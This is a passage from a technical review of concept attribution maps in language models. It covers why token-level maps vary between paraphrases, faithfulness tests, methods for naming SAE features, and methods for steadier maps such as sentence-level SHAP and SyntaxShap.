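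These shares pool the tokens of all texts, so they don't show how much the maps differ from one text to another. A pooled share of 0.4 could mean that every review of a weak plot had strong scores on 40% of its labelled tokens, or that two reviews in five had strong scores on all their labelled tokens and the rest on none. Readers would find the maps consistent in the first case and erratic in the second.

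### Why a few tokens pull ahead

Goldberg and colleagues explain the uneven scores with the same idealised attention step that lets "was" pick up a joy score from its neighbours. They assume that the weight token i gives to token j is proportional to

exp(γ s_i s_j)

where s_i and s_j are the two tokens' concept scores and γ is a positive constant. A token with a high score then attends mostly to other tokens with high scores, and takes in more of the concept. A token with a score of zero attends to all tokens equally and takes in only the average.

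Under this assumption, the gap Δ between the scores of any two tokens changes in one layer to

Δ(new) = (1 + λγV) Δ

where λ is the strength with which the attention step passes the concept on. V is the variance of the scores in the text, weighted by attention and averaged over the range between the two tokens. Unless all scores are equal, V is positive and the gap grows. A second result concerns texts in which most scores are low and a few are high. As long as the attention-weighted scores keep that lopsided shape, gaps near the top grow faster than gaps lower down.

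A small calculation shows both the widening and what follows it. Suppose a text has ten tokens, of which eight score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Applying the same attention step three times gives these scores, with the gaps calculated before rounding:

| Step | Eight weak tokens | Second-highest token | Highest token | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
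| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.57 | 2.97 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 3.21 | 5.48 | 2.09 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 4.72 | 8.59 | 10.95 | 3.87 | 2.35 |

In the first step, the upper gap grows by 39% and the lower gap by 27%. By the third step, the upper gap has almost stopped growing because the top two tokens both attend almost entirely to the highest one and so take in nearly the same amount. The second-highest score rises from 50% of the highest at the start to 78% at the end. With more steps, this ratio would approach one, even though the absolute gap never shrinks. Attention therefore first separates the highest scores and later evens them out in relative terms.

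Real models have a limited number of layers, and other parts of each layer add noise that delays the point at which the scores even out. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models therefore stay in the earlier phase, where a few scores are far above the rest.

The equation also gives a reason for maps to differ between texts: V depends on all the scores in a text, so the same initial gap grows at different rates in different texts. If we replace the token that scores 2 with another 0, the gap between the token that scores 1 and the weak tokens grows by only 5% in the first step, compared with 27% before. So a second strong cue can make a word stand out more on an activation map, although the same cue can lower the word's score under occlusion, as "tedious" did for "dull".

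There is some evidence that trained models contain such attention steps. Goldberg and colleagues looked for attention heads that both respond to a concept's direction and write it back. They found at least one for every concept in every model, with a median of six per concept. They then removed heads at one depth, starting with the best aligned, and measured the difference between the top 5% of scores and the middling ones. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, this difference shrank more than when they removed heads in random order. The three exceptions were all image concepts. The test used GoEmotions and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

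The theory assumes that a few tokens start with higher scores than the rest, but does not explain why. Noise can also hide small differences in score, so a weak but real cue may never stand out from the other words.

### Detecting a concept from its strongest token

If only a few tokens carry a clear signal, the highest score in a text should be a better indicator of whether the concept is present than the average score. Goldberg and colleagues tested this by choosing a threshold and a layer for each concept on one set of texts and applying them to another. The table gives F1 scores for Llama with linear classifiers.

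| What decides whether the concept is present | PERSUADE | El Capitan | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the strongest token | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Score of the averaged vector, with a concept vector learned from averages | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Average of the token scores | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Score of the last token | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Score of a random token | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
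| Asking the model whether the concept is present | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The strongest token was the best indicator in all three collections, and it was also the best with Qwen and linear classifiers. Part of its advantage over the average comes from the task, because a text counts as joyful if any part of it is joyful. If 10 of 100 tokens score 1 and the others 0, the highest score is 1 but the average is 0.1, even without noise. The last token did about as badly as a random one, but its concept vector came from tokens at all positions. A vector learned from last tokens might do better.

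For sarcasm, by contrast, the strongest token came first in only one of eight combinations of model and concept vector, although the differences were often within the margin of error. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that the generated text around the tweets is partly responsible.

They also varied the threshold and found that, for most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of labelled tokens exceeded it. A lower threshold captures more of the labelled passage but also more words from texts without the concept. The best percentage varies between concepts. A fixed 10% worked as well as individual tuning on GoEmotions (F1 of 0.46 against 0.45), but on PERSUADE it lowered the F1 from 0.64 to 0.52, below the averaged vector's 0.55.

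SAE features were an exception. Detection with them was competitive but changed little with the percentage, probably because SAE training already sets most activations to zero. For the other kinds of concept vector, medium shading on an activation map is unreliable. A medium score for "joy" may appear on a joyful word in one text and on an ordinary word in another.

### A target taken from the text itself

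A single concept vector may fit an individual text poorly, so Goldberg and colleagues tried replacing it, for each text, with the average vector of that text's own SuperActivators. They used nine attribution methods to make maps for both versions. The attribution target was the same in form each time:

target = the average of cos(z_i, t) over all tokens i

Here cos is the cosine similarity, z_i is a token's internal vector, and t is either the global concept vector or the local average. They tested only texts that had the concept and contained at least one SuperActivator, so neither version is penalized for texts where the model's internal vectors show no clear sign of the concept.

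The table gives the F1 for agreement between the maps and the human labels, again for Llama with linear classifiers. Each cell gives the F1 for the global target first, then the local one. COCO is the only image collection in the table.

| Method | PERSUADE | El Capitan | GoEmotions | COCO (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.32 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.34 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.49 → 0.55 |
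| RISE | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.39 | 0.35 → 0.40 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.39 → 0.39 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.36 → 0.38 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.43 → 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.39 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.28 → 0.34 | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| FullGrad | 0.25 → 0.27 | 0.35 → 0.38 | 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.39 |
| CALM | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.30 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.41 |
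| MFABA | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.35 → 0.39 |
| Similarity read directly at each token | 0.35 → 0.21 | 0.44 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.42 | 0.65 → 0.50 |

The local target matches or beats the global one for all nine methods, but the gains in text are small, averaging about 0.03 on PERSUADE, 0.02 on El Capitan and 0.05 on GoEmotions. The standard errors on El Capitan are around 0.1, several times the gain. The agreement across methods offers some reassurance, but less than nine independent experiments would, because all the methods explain the same model and concepts. The choice of method matters more than the choice of target. With the local target on PERSUADE, F1 ranges from 0.27 for FullGrad to 0.45 for Grad-CAM.

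On GoEmotions, an activation map, which reads the global concept score directly at each token, scores 0.52, while none of the nine attribution methods exceeds 0.39. The activation map also scores higher on the COCO images. It may suit this test because annotators marked whole passages and attention spreads a concept among neighbouring words. In the gratitude comment, an attribution map that highlights only "thank you" would miss most of the labelled tokens, even if those two words produced the entire score. The comparison therefore doesn't show which map better describes the model.

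Goldberg and colleagues also ran insertion and deletion tests, which do not rely on human labels. An insertion test adds the tokens with the highest scores first and tracks how quickly the target rises, so a higher result is better. A deletion test removes those tokens first, so a lower result is better. They report that the local target did better on both tests for every method and collection tested. On PERSUADE, its results ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 for insertion and from 0.01 to 0.02 for deletion.

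The insertion and deletion tests measure the target itself, which differs between the two versions. A text's tokens may well resemble an average of some of their own vectors more than a direction learned from other texts, which would raise the insertion result regardless of the map's quality. But this would tend to raise the deletion result too, and that result was lower, so the difference in targets is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

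The local target also makes texts harder to compare, because the vector of a strong token contains the concept along with much else about its sentence. Suppose the joy vector is (1, 0) and the local target, the vector of the strongest token in a post about a dog, is (0.8, 0.6), where the second coordinate stands for dogs. A word with the vector (0, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0 to the joy vector but 0.6 to the local target, so the map for "joy" may credit words about dogs.

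In a post about a holiday, the local target would include the holiday instead. The two posts' maps would then show different quantities under the same name, and some of the difference between the maps would come from the targets. The same applies to two versions of one sentence if rewording changes which tokens exceed the threshold. The local target can improve the map of an individual text, but comparing maps requires a fixed target.

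### SAE features that follow particular tokens

A concept that people can express in many ways may end up as an SAE feature for one common word. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason. They model the internal vector of a reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g varies from text to text across many other directions. An SAE has to rebuild h while paying a penalty for each bit of activation it uses. In their simplified version, the best solution shrinks every coordinate towards zero by the same amount and erases any coordinate smaller than that amount.

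For example, suppose the cue has a size of 1, and the varying part also has a total size of 1, spread over 100 coordinates of 0.1 each. If the penalty shrinks each coordinate by 0.2, the cue shrinks to 0.8 and the varying part disappears. If the 100 coordinates instead vary at random around that typical size, the formula of Ma and colleagues implies that at most about 5% of the varying part's squared length survives on average. They present the model as a motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

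For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data, the researchers selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning texts from other texts. They found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into texts without reasoning, for example three single tokens or one sequence of three. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became active.

Each feature is classified by whichever way of inserting tokens had the strongest effect, which tends to raise these percentages. The result also matters less for some concepts than for others. Inserting "delighted" into a neutral text should activate a feature for joy, whereas inserting "wait" does not turn a text into reasoning.

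For the features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had a language model search for counterexamples. It found non-reasoning texts that activated the features, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the meaning but suppressed the activation. Like the searches for harmful synonyms, this one doesn't show how often an ordinary paraphrase has such an effect.

A feature tied to a token would make a concept's maps look more consistent and less complete than they should. If a "weak plot" feature responded mainly to "dragged", its activation map would mark that word in every review that contains it. The feature might stay inactive on "The story never gets going", leaving nothing to map. An analyst who compared only texts that activate the feature would find very little variation, so the comparison also needs to include texts that express the concept without activating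 it.

### Features that peak on function words

Some features are most active on words such as "is" and "the", which have no obvious connection with the concept. The model may be storing information about the concept at those words, as models can store sentiment at punctuation, or the feature may be active there because it helps to produce the next word.

Birardi and Paulo (2026) give an example from Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that breaks down the computations between attention steps. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature was most active at "is", so a reader might think it detects that word. Birardi and Paulo then tested the feature on five related prompts. In one that ended with "is the capital city", the feature was active at "is" but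 about twice as active at "the", directly before "capital".

Birardi and Paulo conclude that the feature promotes "capital" as an upcoming word, and name it "Say (capital)". But in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", the feature peaks on "is", which comes before the name of a capital, not the word "capital". A single text can be misleading, because an activation map of the first prompt would mark "is" and a map of another would mark "the", even though the feature may serve the same function in both.

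Birardi and Paulo use a rule to name such features. If a feature peaks on a function word, a program searches up to seven tokens away for the nearest content word, forwards from an article and backwards from the possessive "'s". Features in the later half of the network that consistently peak on function words get the name of the content word they seem to promote.

An analyst could use the same rule to move the shading on an activation map from "the" to "capital", which would make the map easier to read. The map still would not show attribution, because a left-to-right model processes "the" before "capital". An attribution map would shade whichever earlier words led the model to predict "capital".

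To test the names, they suppressed the features named after one US state and its cities and strengthened those named after another, for 2,450 pairs of states. With the best choice of features for each pair, the model's answer switched to the intended capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features. The rate was 77.8% for books and their authors but only 18.9% for paintings and their painters. These results support the names of whole groups of features, many of which peak on content words, so they provide little evidence about how often the seven-token search finds the right word.

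The search also depends on the language's grammar. French expresses possession with "de" before the owner, as in "la capitale du Texas", while English can put "'s" after it. The list of function words and the direction of the search would therefore need adapting for each language. Even in English, rewording "Texas's capital" as "the capital of Texas" changes which rule applies.

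## Does this variation make word-level explanations unreliable?

A map that changes from one text to another may still be reliable, because the model may have computed the concept from different words in each. The change may also come from an error in the attribution method or from a concept vector that fits one of the texts poorly. A few extra tests can often tell these causes apart. The variation hardly affects the claim that a concept is present somewhere in a text, but it can overturn the claim that one particular word produced it.

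### Should similar texts get similar maps?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the assumptions behind published tests of faithfulness. One is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg don't defend this rule themselves, but describe it as one that other researchers rely on. The rule concerns predictions, and the version for concepts would be that two paraphrases with the same concept score should get the same map.

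Under this rule, one pair of paraphrases with equal scores and different maps is enough to reject a method, while approving one would require checking an enormous number of pairs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They add that robustness tests are hard to apply to text because words, unlike pixel values, can't change by a tiny amount.

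*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) argues that similar outputs don't imply similar reasoning. A classifier reduces a long calculation to one of a few classes, so two texts can get the same class through quite different calculations. In that case, a faithful method should produce different maps. This objection applies to the searches for harmful synonyms and misspellings, which required only that the predicted class stay the same.

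A concept score is a number, so requiring equal scores is stricter than requiring the same class, but many different internal vectors can still have the same score. With the concept vector (0.6, 0.8), the internal vectors (2, 1) and (1.2, 1.6) both score 2.0. Similarly, two reviews could have the same "weak plot" score but different internal vectors.

Stability is also a poor goal on its own. A method that gave every word an equal share would produce identical maps for the two versions of the film review without explaining either. Layer activation, which ignores the attribution target, came close to this in Zaman and Belinkov's comparison of translations.

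If an analyst can always explain a changed map as a change in the model's computation, no result can count against the attribution method. When only the random seed changes, the difference between two maps has to come from the method. When the maps for two paraphrases differ, an analyst who claims that the model computed the concept differently needs separate evidence for that claim.

### The model, the method or the vector

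Suppose the concept is "complaint" and the two messages are "I want a refund for this." and "A refund for this is what I want." The map gives nearly all of the score to "refund" in the first message and to the full stop in the second.

The model may really depend on different tokens in the two messages, for example because it collects information at the full stop in the second. A deletion test would then confirm both maps. Removing "refund" would lower the concept score much more in the first message than in the second, and removing the full stop would do the reverse. A second attribution method based on a different principle, or a concept vector learned from new examples, should also give roughly the same two maps.

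If the attribution method is wrong about the second message, removing the full stop will hardly change the concept score, while removing "refund" will lower it. A different method would probably shade "refund" in both messages. Refitting the vector wouldn't help, because the same method would probably produce the same error.

A badly fitting vector is harder to detect. If the examples used to learn the "complaint" vector all end alike, the vector can partly represent that sentence ending. The score of the second message then really depends on the full stop, so the map would pass the deletion test and a second method would produce a matching map. Only a vector learned from examples with both structures would make the score depend on "refund" again.

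| Cause of the difference | Deletion and insertion tests | Second method | Refitted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses different tokens | Both maps pass | Same difference | Same difference |
| The attribution method is wrong | At least one map fails | Difference shrinks or moves | Difference remains |
| The vector fits one text badly | Both maps pass | Same difference | Difference shrinks |

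The deletion test and the second method check the map against the concept score, but neither checks whether the score measures the concept. The analyst therefore can't tell a real difference in the model from a badly fitting vector without refitting the vector on different concept examples, not just different random reference texts. The analyst should also check that the new vector still recognises the concept in other texts, because a vector for a slightly different concept would change the maps too.

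### Blind spots of the tests

A deletion test can't expose an error caused by removing words, because it removes words too. If the model gives unusual output for a sentence without a full stop, occlusion gives the full stop a high score and the deletion test confirms it. The second method should therefore leave the words in place, as Integrated Gradients does.

Deletion can also fail a reasonable map. Suppose that two words get equal shares of a concept score of 1, and the test starts with one of them:

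| How the words work together | Score after deleting the first word | Score with only the first word inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough ("dull", "tedious") | 1 | 1 |
| Both words are needed ("plot", "dragged") | 0 | 0 |

If either word is enough, deletion makes the map look wrong and insertion makes it look right. If the concept needs both words, the reverse happens. It helps to run both tests and also to remove the two words together. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures for predictions that make the same distinction. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the highest-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency measures the model's output when only those words remain.

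Some insertion and deletion tests add or remove whole concepts instead of words. Jourdan and colleagues ranked COCKATIEL's concepts by their importance for a prediction, then removed or added them in that order and tracked the class score. On ten sets of 10,000 film reviews, this order did better than a random one. The result supports the concept ranking but doesn't test the word maps.

### Asking people which words matter

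Zhao and colleagues had four PhD students read 100 news items, each with the topic a BERT classifier had predicted. For each item, the students picked up to three words that they considered most causal for that topic, even if the topic seemed wrong. They agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For an article about Google's share price, one reader picked "devalued", "shares" and "price", and another picked "devalued", "shares" and "google".

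The researchers then averaged each method's impact scores over all the words that at least one student had picked, which gave 0.83 for HI-Concept and 0.41 for ConceptSHAP, the older method it extends. They don't report the average for words nobody picked, so a method that scored every word higher would also have come out ahead. The impact score also combines the maps of up to three concepts, and the students were thinking about the predicted topic, so the study doesn't show whether the map for any single concept was right.

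A more basic objection applies to using such a study to test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. People can judge plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems. Few readers would pick a full stop as the cause of a complaint, even if the model relied on it. The danger is greatest when a map is plausible but unfaithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction about reoffending and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

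Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that shades random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions with better-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the shading had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. For the same reason, Fel and colleagues measured usefulness and not faithfulness in their image study, where people predicted a classifier's output. Jourdan and colleagues left this kind of test for future work on COCKATIEL.

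Le Bail and colleagues avoid human ratings because they are hard to reproduce, and language model ratings because they depend on the wording of the prompt. They instead use ConceptSim, which measures the similarity among the sentences that activate a concept. A concept that is active only on sentences about basketball would score well regardless of which words its maps highlight. ConceptSim can therefore show that a concept is coherent, but it can't show which of two conflicting word maps is correct.

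### Four claims and how much they can bear

We need only the concept score to say that a concept is present in a text. Jourdan and colleagues found it practical to count a concept as present if its coefficient is in the top 10% of that concept's values. If two paraphrases both score above that cutoff, the concept counts as present in both, even if their maps shade different words. A badly fitting vector does matter, because it changes the score.

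The claim that a concept sits in a certain span can still hold when the scores shift between words within that span. Suppose "plot" has 0.3 of the score and "dragged" has 0.6 in one version of a review, and the other version reverses these shares. The top word changes, but the two words together have 0.9 in both versions. Span claims must still be checked against marked passages, because even the best maps in the SuperActivator work matched such passages only moderately.

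To claim that a particular word caused the score, an analyst needs insertion and deletion results for that text. The claim should also specify whether the word was necessary, sufficient or one contribution among several. Variation between paraphrases weakens this kind of claim most. If "dragged" causes most of the score in one version and little in the other, a claim about its effect may be accurate for each version, but neither claim carries over to the other.

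A single attribution map cannot support the claim that a concept means certain words, because that claim is about the concept in general. Supporting it requires many texts, including some that express the concept without those words and some that contain the words without expressing the concept.

Jacovi and Goldberg similarly suggest that researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of the input space, rather than ask whether it is faithful or not. A method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for answering questions. For concept maps, this could mean reporting deletion results separately for each kind of sentence. If 90% of affirmative sentences pass but only 40% of negated ones do, a collection with nine affirmative sentences for every negated one has an overall pass rate of 85%, which hides the low rate for negated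 sentences.

### An average that describes no text

Suppose 100 customer messages all contain the word "refund" and end in a full stop. In 50 of them, the map for "complaint" puts the whole score on "refund". In the other 50, it puts the whole score on the full stop. The mean score is 0.5 for each token, although no message has a map that splits the score evenly.

The mean would be the same if every message divided its score equally between the two tokens, but comparing the maps in pairs shows the difference. With equal division, every pair has a shared mass of 1. In the original collection, a pair's shared mass is 1 if both messages come from the same half and 0 otherwise, so it averages about 0.49.

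A list of top words is even more misleading if a program drops punctuation before making it. "Refund" is then the only word left, so the concept looks perfectly consistent even though half of the maps gave that word no attribution.

Signed scores can also cancel when averaged. If "good" scores 0.5 in 50 reviews and −0.5 in 50 others where a negation precedes it, its mean is zero, so it would disappear from the list despite mattering in every review.

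Even without cancellation, the ranking depends on how the program combines the scores. Suppose "service" scores 0.1 in each of 90 reviews and "refund" scores 0.9 in each of five others. Adding up the scores puts "service" first, with 9 against 4.5. Averaging over only the reviews that contain each word puts "refund" first, with 0.9 against 0.1. The sum shows which words contribute most across the whole collection, and the average shows which contribute most when they occur.

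Le Bail and colleagues make the same distinction for the effect of a concept on predictions. With Pythia-1B, their ClassifSAE concepts were active in 8.5% of texts on average. Deleting a concept changed 14.9% of the predictions on the texts where it was active. For a concept with these values, deletion would change only 1.3% of the predictions across all texts, because most texts don't contain the concept. They report the effect on the texts where the concept is active so that rare concepts don't look unimportant.

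### Naming a concept by its top words

Researchers often summarise a concept with a word cloud, in which more important words appear larger, but the cloud need not be based on attribution maps. Le Bail and colleagues combine up to 500 of the sentences that most activate a concept into one document and size the words by TF-IDF, a measure that favours words frequent in one document and rare in others. A large word is therefore typical of those sentences but may have contributed nothing to the concept score. For example, "Olympic" could be the largest word in the cloud for a concept that responds mainly to match results.

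GPT-4 named each concept with two keywords after being shown the 20 sentences that activated it most. The concepts for the GPT-J model were active in about 8.3% of news items on average, which is around 630 items in a test set of 7,600. Twenty sentences would be about 3% of those, so a name based on them may not fit the items that activate the concept less strongly.

Jourdan and colleagues named COCKATIEL's concepts by hand, based on the most important words and clauses, with names such as "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie". They admit that this step "will not be identical depending on who is looking". To make it more objective, they suggest using topic models, which group words that tend to occur together.

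Readers can easily disagree about what a keyword list means. Zhao and colleagues interpret one that includes "stocks", "oil", "dollar" and "crude" as world news, especially global finance, but the news collection also has a Business category, which many readers would choose instead. They call another concept, from an earlier layer, a government concept. That name fits "government" and "security" in its word cloud but draws attention away from words it doesn't fit, such as "baseball".

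Differences between maps make this problem worse. If the maps attribute the concept "complaint" to the word "refund" in one group of texts and to "waited" in another, a person who looks at the first group may name the concept "refunds" and a person who looks at the second may name it "delays", and each name would fit the maps that person saw.

### Testing a name against new texts

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tested descriptions of individual neurons and SAE features with four measures:

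- Clarity shows whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than ordinary texts do.
- Responsiveness shows whether natural texts that express the described concept activate the feature more than other natural texts.
- Purity falls when texts without the concept also activate the feature strongly.
- Faithfulness, in their sense, shows whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

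Clarity is the measure that best exposes a name taken from a top word. If P is the share of comparisons in which a text written from the description activates the feature more than an ordinary text, then

clarity = |2P − 1|

This score is 0 if the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 if they separate completely. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". A language model given this description will write texts about belts that mostly lack the expression, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were still high because the description is close to the real concept. An analyst who looked only at the texts that activate the feature would repeatedly see "belt" and have little reason to doubt the description.

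Another feature reacts strongly to "each", but also to many unrelated words, so both clarity and purity are lower. The top word is correct but accounts for only part of what the feature reacts to.

Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen features from one layer of each model. Neurons in Gemma-2-2B had an average clarity of 0.67, compared with 0.57 for SAE features. The SAE features scored higher on responsiveness (0.78 against 0.74) and purity (0.69 against 0.61). So SAE features respond more selectively, but they are harder to describe precisely enough to write new examples. With 65,000 SAE features instead of 16,000, clarity fell to 0.46. Puri and colleagues suspect that a larger SAE splits concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to describe.

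They also compared several ways of producing descriptions for SAE features:

| Source of the description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness (steering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Neuronpedia, a public database of features | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Words that the feature promotes in the output | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| A language model shown the strongest examples | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

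TF-IDF, the measure used for Le Bail and colleagues' word clouds, had the lowest purity. Descriptions based on the output were best at predicting a feature's effect on the model's writing, but worst on clarity and responsiveness. So a name that describes what activates a feature may be a poor guide to what the feature does, and vice versa.

The last row's lead is probably somewhat too large, since Puri and colleagues used FADE itself to improve that method's prompts. The ratings also come from a language model, GPT-4o mini. It agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, but only 45% of the borderline ones. The measures leave out these borderline texts. All four measures treat a concept as present or absent in a whole text, so a name can score well on all of them even if the concept's maps shade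 different words from text to text.

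## What makes the maps steadier, and at what cost?

Analysts can make word maps steadier by scoring units larger than words, removing words more carefully, merging several attribution methods, or learning concepts from longer passages. Each approach addresses only some causes of variation, and part of the added steadiness comes from showing less detail. All the evidence comes from text, and only the work on longer passages is about concepts. The rest explains a model's prediction or its written response.

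### Scoring whole sentences

A map with one score per sentence doesn't show when credit moves between words in the same sentence. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared such maps with token maps for the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. Their main method was SHAP, which averages over many combinations of removed units. They computed sentence scores directly, by removing and restoring whole sentences, and indirectly, by scoring tokens and adding up the scores in each sentence.

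They explained each text ten times with the same model and measured how much the top quarter of the units overlapped from run to run. The table shows how many percentage points higher the typical overlap was for sentences than for tokens, with the range across the four models.

| Texts | Average number of sentences | Whole sentences removed | Token scores added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10 | +62 to +67 | −5 to 0 |
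| Medical abstracts | 8 | +25 to +65 | −2 to +13 |
| Wikipedia articles | 117 | +12 to +36 | −17 to +8 |

Removing whole sentences made the maps steadier in all 12 combinations of model and data, but adding up token scores made them less steady in 8 of the 12.

The direct version is probably steadier because it has less sampling error. SHAP tried 2,048 combinations plus two for every unit. That is enough to cover all 1,024 combinations of a review with 10 sentences, but a review with 300 tokens has more than 10⁹⁰. Wikipedia articles have far too many combinations to cover whether the units are sentences or tokens, and the gain there is smaller. Adding token scores together doesn't remove their sampling error. If 20 tokens have independent errors of about 0.01 each, their sum has an error of about 0.045, and positive and negative scores may cancel, leaving little besides the error.

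Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained model's maps with those of a copy whose final layers had random weights. A faithful method should usually give the two models different maps. With SHAP, which scored sentences directly, the maps of the two models overlapped less for sentences than for tokens in 10 of 12 combinations. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up token scores to get sentence scores, they overlapped more for sentences in 10 of 12. The addition made maps look alike even for models that usually made different predictions, so the sentence maps were smoother but not more faithful.

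Even the direct version is less precise than a token map. The researchers removed the highest-scoring units until BERT's classification of a film review changed. With SHAP, they had to remove 15% of the text using token scores, 61% using direct sentence scores and 68% using added-up scores. Some of the increase is unavoidable, because removing a sentence also removes words that didn't matter.

The review "The acting was superb, but the plot dragged" is a single sentence, as is the version that starts with "although". A sentence-level map would give the whole "weak plot" score to one unit in both cases, so the two maps would match perfectly but would not separate the plot from the acting. COCKATIEL's clause masking would at least separate them.

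The evidence that sentence maps help readers is also weak. Paid workers labelled texts with BERT's most important tokens or sentences highlighted, covering up to 10% of the text. On film reviews, they were right 87% of the time without highlights, 80% with tokens highlighted and 84% with sentences highlighted. On Wikipedia articles, where they had to spot promotional writing, the figures were 62%, 61% and 65%. Zafar and colleagues call the advantage of sentences over tokens significant, but the difference in accuracy did not pass their own corrected threshold on either task.

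### Removing words according to the grammar

Deleting words at random produces many fragments that nobody would write, and a model's output may change because of the broken sentence as well as the missing word. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024), which explains next-word predictions, restricts which fragments the model is given.

A parser first arranges the sentence as a tree. The main verb is usually at the top, its subject and object are one level down, and the words that depend on those are lower still. At each level, the method keeps all the words above, drops all the words below, and tries every combination within the level. The score of word i is

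φ_i = (1/N_i) Σ_S [p(S with i) − p(S)]

where p is the probability of the predicted next word and S runs over the N_i permitted combinations without word i, from its own level and those above.

In "The plot dragged", the tree runs from "dragged" to "plot" to "the". The score of "the" is the average effect of adding it to an empty text, to "dragged" and to "plot dragged". The method skips the combination that has "plot" without its verb but still tests "the dragged", so it reduces the number of broken fragments but doesn't eliminate them. It also needs far fewer comparisons than a full calculation over all combinations, 238 instead of 24,576 for a twelve-word sentence with 1, 4, 4 and 3 words on the tree's four levels.

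Amara and colleagues tested whether similar predictions get similar maps. They used 267 pairs of short sentences that differed by a negation or by "with" and "without", and compared how Mistral 7B's maps ranked the words other than the negation. In 90 pairs, the model predicted the same next word for both sentences. For example, it continued both "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a" with "super". The difference in map similarity between these 90 pairs and the rest was larger for SyntaxShap than for the other methods. But the sentences in a pair mean different things, so the test doesn't cover paraphrases. The test also assumes that a shared next word implies shared reasoning, which *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* disputes.

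The faithfulness results depend on the model. The researchers kept the top-scoring half of the words and added up how far the probabilities of the ten most likely next words fell. A lower total is better.

| How the words were ranked | Mistral, negation | Mistral, stories | GPT-2, negation | GPT-2, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.574 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.578 |
| Replacing one word at a time | 0.594 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.253 |
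| Sampling all kinds of combinations | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.284 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap, weighted by level | 0.449 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.414 |

Respecting the grammar doesn't guarantee a more faithful map. SyntaxShap, which does respect it, did best on Mistral, where the two standard methods did worse than a random ranking. But on GPT-2, where the standard methods worked well, both of them beat SyntaxShap.

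In 22 sentences, Mistral predicted the next word as if a negation were absent, as in "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation word first more than 80% of the time. Amara and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's reasoning differs from what people expect. The ranking could also be an error of the method, because "not" often sits near the top of the tree, where SyntaxShap tests it alongside very few other words.

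The tree can even make the method treat two paraphrases differently. In "The critic praised the film", "critic" is one step below the verb. In "The film was praised by the critic", a parser may attach "critic" to "by", two steps below the verb. The method then tests "critic" in different combinations, and the weighted version multiplies its score by 1/3 instead of 1/2.

SyntaxShap's scores also no longer add up to the model's output. The experiments covered single, unpunctuated English sentences of up to 15 tokens, so they left out the commas and full stops where some models store sentiment. A concept score could replace the probability p in the formula, but these results don't show how well that would work.

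### Swapping a word instead of deleting it

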